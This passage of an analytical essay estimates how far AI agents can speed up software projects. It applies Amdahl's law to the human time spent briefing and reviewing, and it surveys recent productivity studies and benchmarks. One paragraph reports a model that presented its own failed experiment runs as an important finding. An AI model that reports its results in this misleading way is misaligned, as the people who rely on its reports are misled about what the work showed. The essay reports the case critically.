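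Besides coding, agents did much of what a senior programmer would once have done. They divided the manuals into tasks, though a manual that lists every feature makes a program much easier to split, and produced structures that rarely needed major changes. They also ran most of the security review without help, writing inputs to trigger suspected faults and using standard tools to confirm them.

Sumner had a similar role in the port of Bun. Neither he nor the operator of the utilities project reported how many hours went to each activity, so it is hard to say how much of a month-long project still needs a person.

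### How much time splitting can save

The effect of those hours is easy to calculate. Suppose a project takes one person 160 hours, and 32 of them go on work that agents can't do, such as talking to customers, choosing the design and accepting the result. Even if agents did the other 128 hours of work instantly, the project would still take 32 hours, so the speed-up couldn't exceed 160/32, or 5. If the person also spends 16 hours dividing the work and writing briefs, which would be unnecessary when working alone, the limit falls to 160/48, or about 3.3. Computer scientists call a limit of this kind Amdahl's law. In general,

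speed-up = (H + A) / (H + D + A/k),

where H is the time for work that stays human, A is the time a person would need for the work that agents take over, D is the extra time for dividing and briefing, and k is how many times faster than a person the agents work.

| Speed of the agents | No time for dividing and briefing | 16 hours for dividing and briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast as a person | 1.7 | 1.4 |
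| 10 times as fast | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| 100 times as fast | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Instant | 5.0 | 3.3 |

If agents are already ten times as fast as a person, making them instant raises the speed-up from 2.6 to 3.3. Halving the 48 human hours instead raises it to 4.3. A person who works on other projects while the agents run spends 48 hours on this one no matter how slow the agents are. That person could handle about 3.3 such projects in a month, so the limit then applies to labour rather than calendar time.

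If a person needs half an hour to brief an agent on each piece, cutting 128 hours of work into four-hour pieces takes 32 briefs, or 16 hours. With one-hour pieces, briefing takes 64 hours and the limit drops to 1.7. With 16-hour pieces, briefing takes four hours and the limit is 4.4. So longer time horizons save human time even on a project that splits perfectly, unless another agent writes the briefs.

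Reviews add to the total as well. If a person spends 15 minutes on each review of the 32 four-hour pieces, and half of all submissions fail, as in METR's maintainer study, each piece needs two reviews on average. That adds 16 hours and lowers the speed-up limit from 3.3 to 2.5. If only one submission in ten failed, the reviews would take about nine hours and the limit would be 2.8. Repairs can limit the speed-up just as much. In the 2025 trial, fixing code that had already passed its tests would have taken a third of the original time, which limits the speed-up to 3 even before counting the time spent reading the code.

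The 32 hours are an assumption, and the true figure varies enormously between projects. Even if Sumner worked 12 hours a day on Bun for all 11 days, he spent 132 hours on a port that he thought would have taken people 6,000, about 45 times as long. But in a port, hardly anyone has to ask what the program should do. An ordinary month-long project could reach the 20-fold speed-up that Kokotajlo associated with an automated coder only if people spent no more than eight hours on it, including the time to understand what the customer wants.

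### Which of those hours agents are taking over

People already need less time for work with a clear measure of success. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. If the 48 human hours in the example shrank by the same factor of 1.8, the limit would rise from 3.3 to about 6. But many of those 48 hours go on questions whose answers, unlike a script's running time, can't be checked in minutes.

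Agents are further behind on questions of that kind. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that their institute, Epoch AI, had given six models 11 of its own tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research. It judged the results by the standards it applies to staff. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A person would still have had to find and fix the faults in every result, so this doesn't mean the models saved 65% of the work.

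One of the mistakes shows why deciding whether to accept the result is hard to delegate. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their word budget so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Its code had run and its report was complete, so checking for either would not have caught the error. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that needs judgment. They also dropped the task of making a basic chart from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Even the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of the staff standard in Hong's November comparison.

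Progress looks faster when people judge complete pieces of work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports how often agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent managed this on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out, and Fable 5 now does so on 15.8%. The newer models also had better tools. The projects include architecture, animation and audio as well as web applications, so the figure isn't a success rate for software.

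Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks from private company code, such as correcting bills and moving customers to a new system. An agent has to work out each company's rules and fit its changes to them. Fable 5.1, the best agent, completed 38.8% of its attempts. With only ten tasks, replacing one or two could have changed that figure a lot. Still, it's striking that the best agent failed most of its attempts when each task was a single change to an existing product, much smaller than a month of work.

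Some experienced users are far more impressed. The newsletter Latent Space had early access to GPT-6 Astra in September and used more than 20 billion tokens on every practical task its writers could think of. They concluded that the model belongs to a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". This conflicts less with the benchmarks than it seems to, because the writers chose the tasks, knew what they wanted and could judge the results. Benchmarks on real work try to remove the hours people spend doing this.

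METR found a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic, which gives an idea of the combined effect on a company that uses agents heavily. Mowshowitz summarizes the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times, with AI probably accounting for most of the increase. In the formula, if agents worked instantly, a twofold speed-up would mean that people still do half of the original hours. But AI research also has to wait for computing power and for experiments to finish, so the human share of the work could be well below half.
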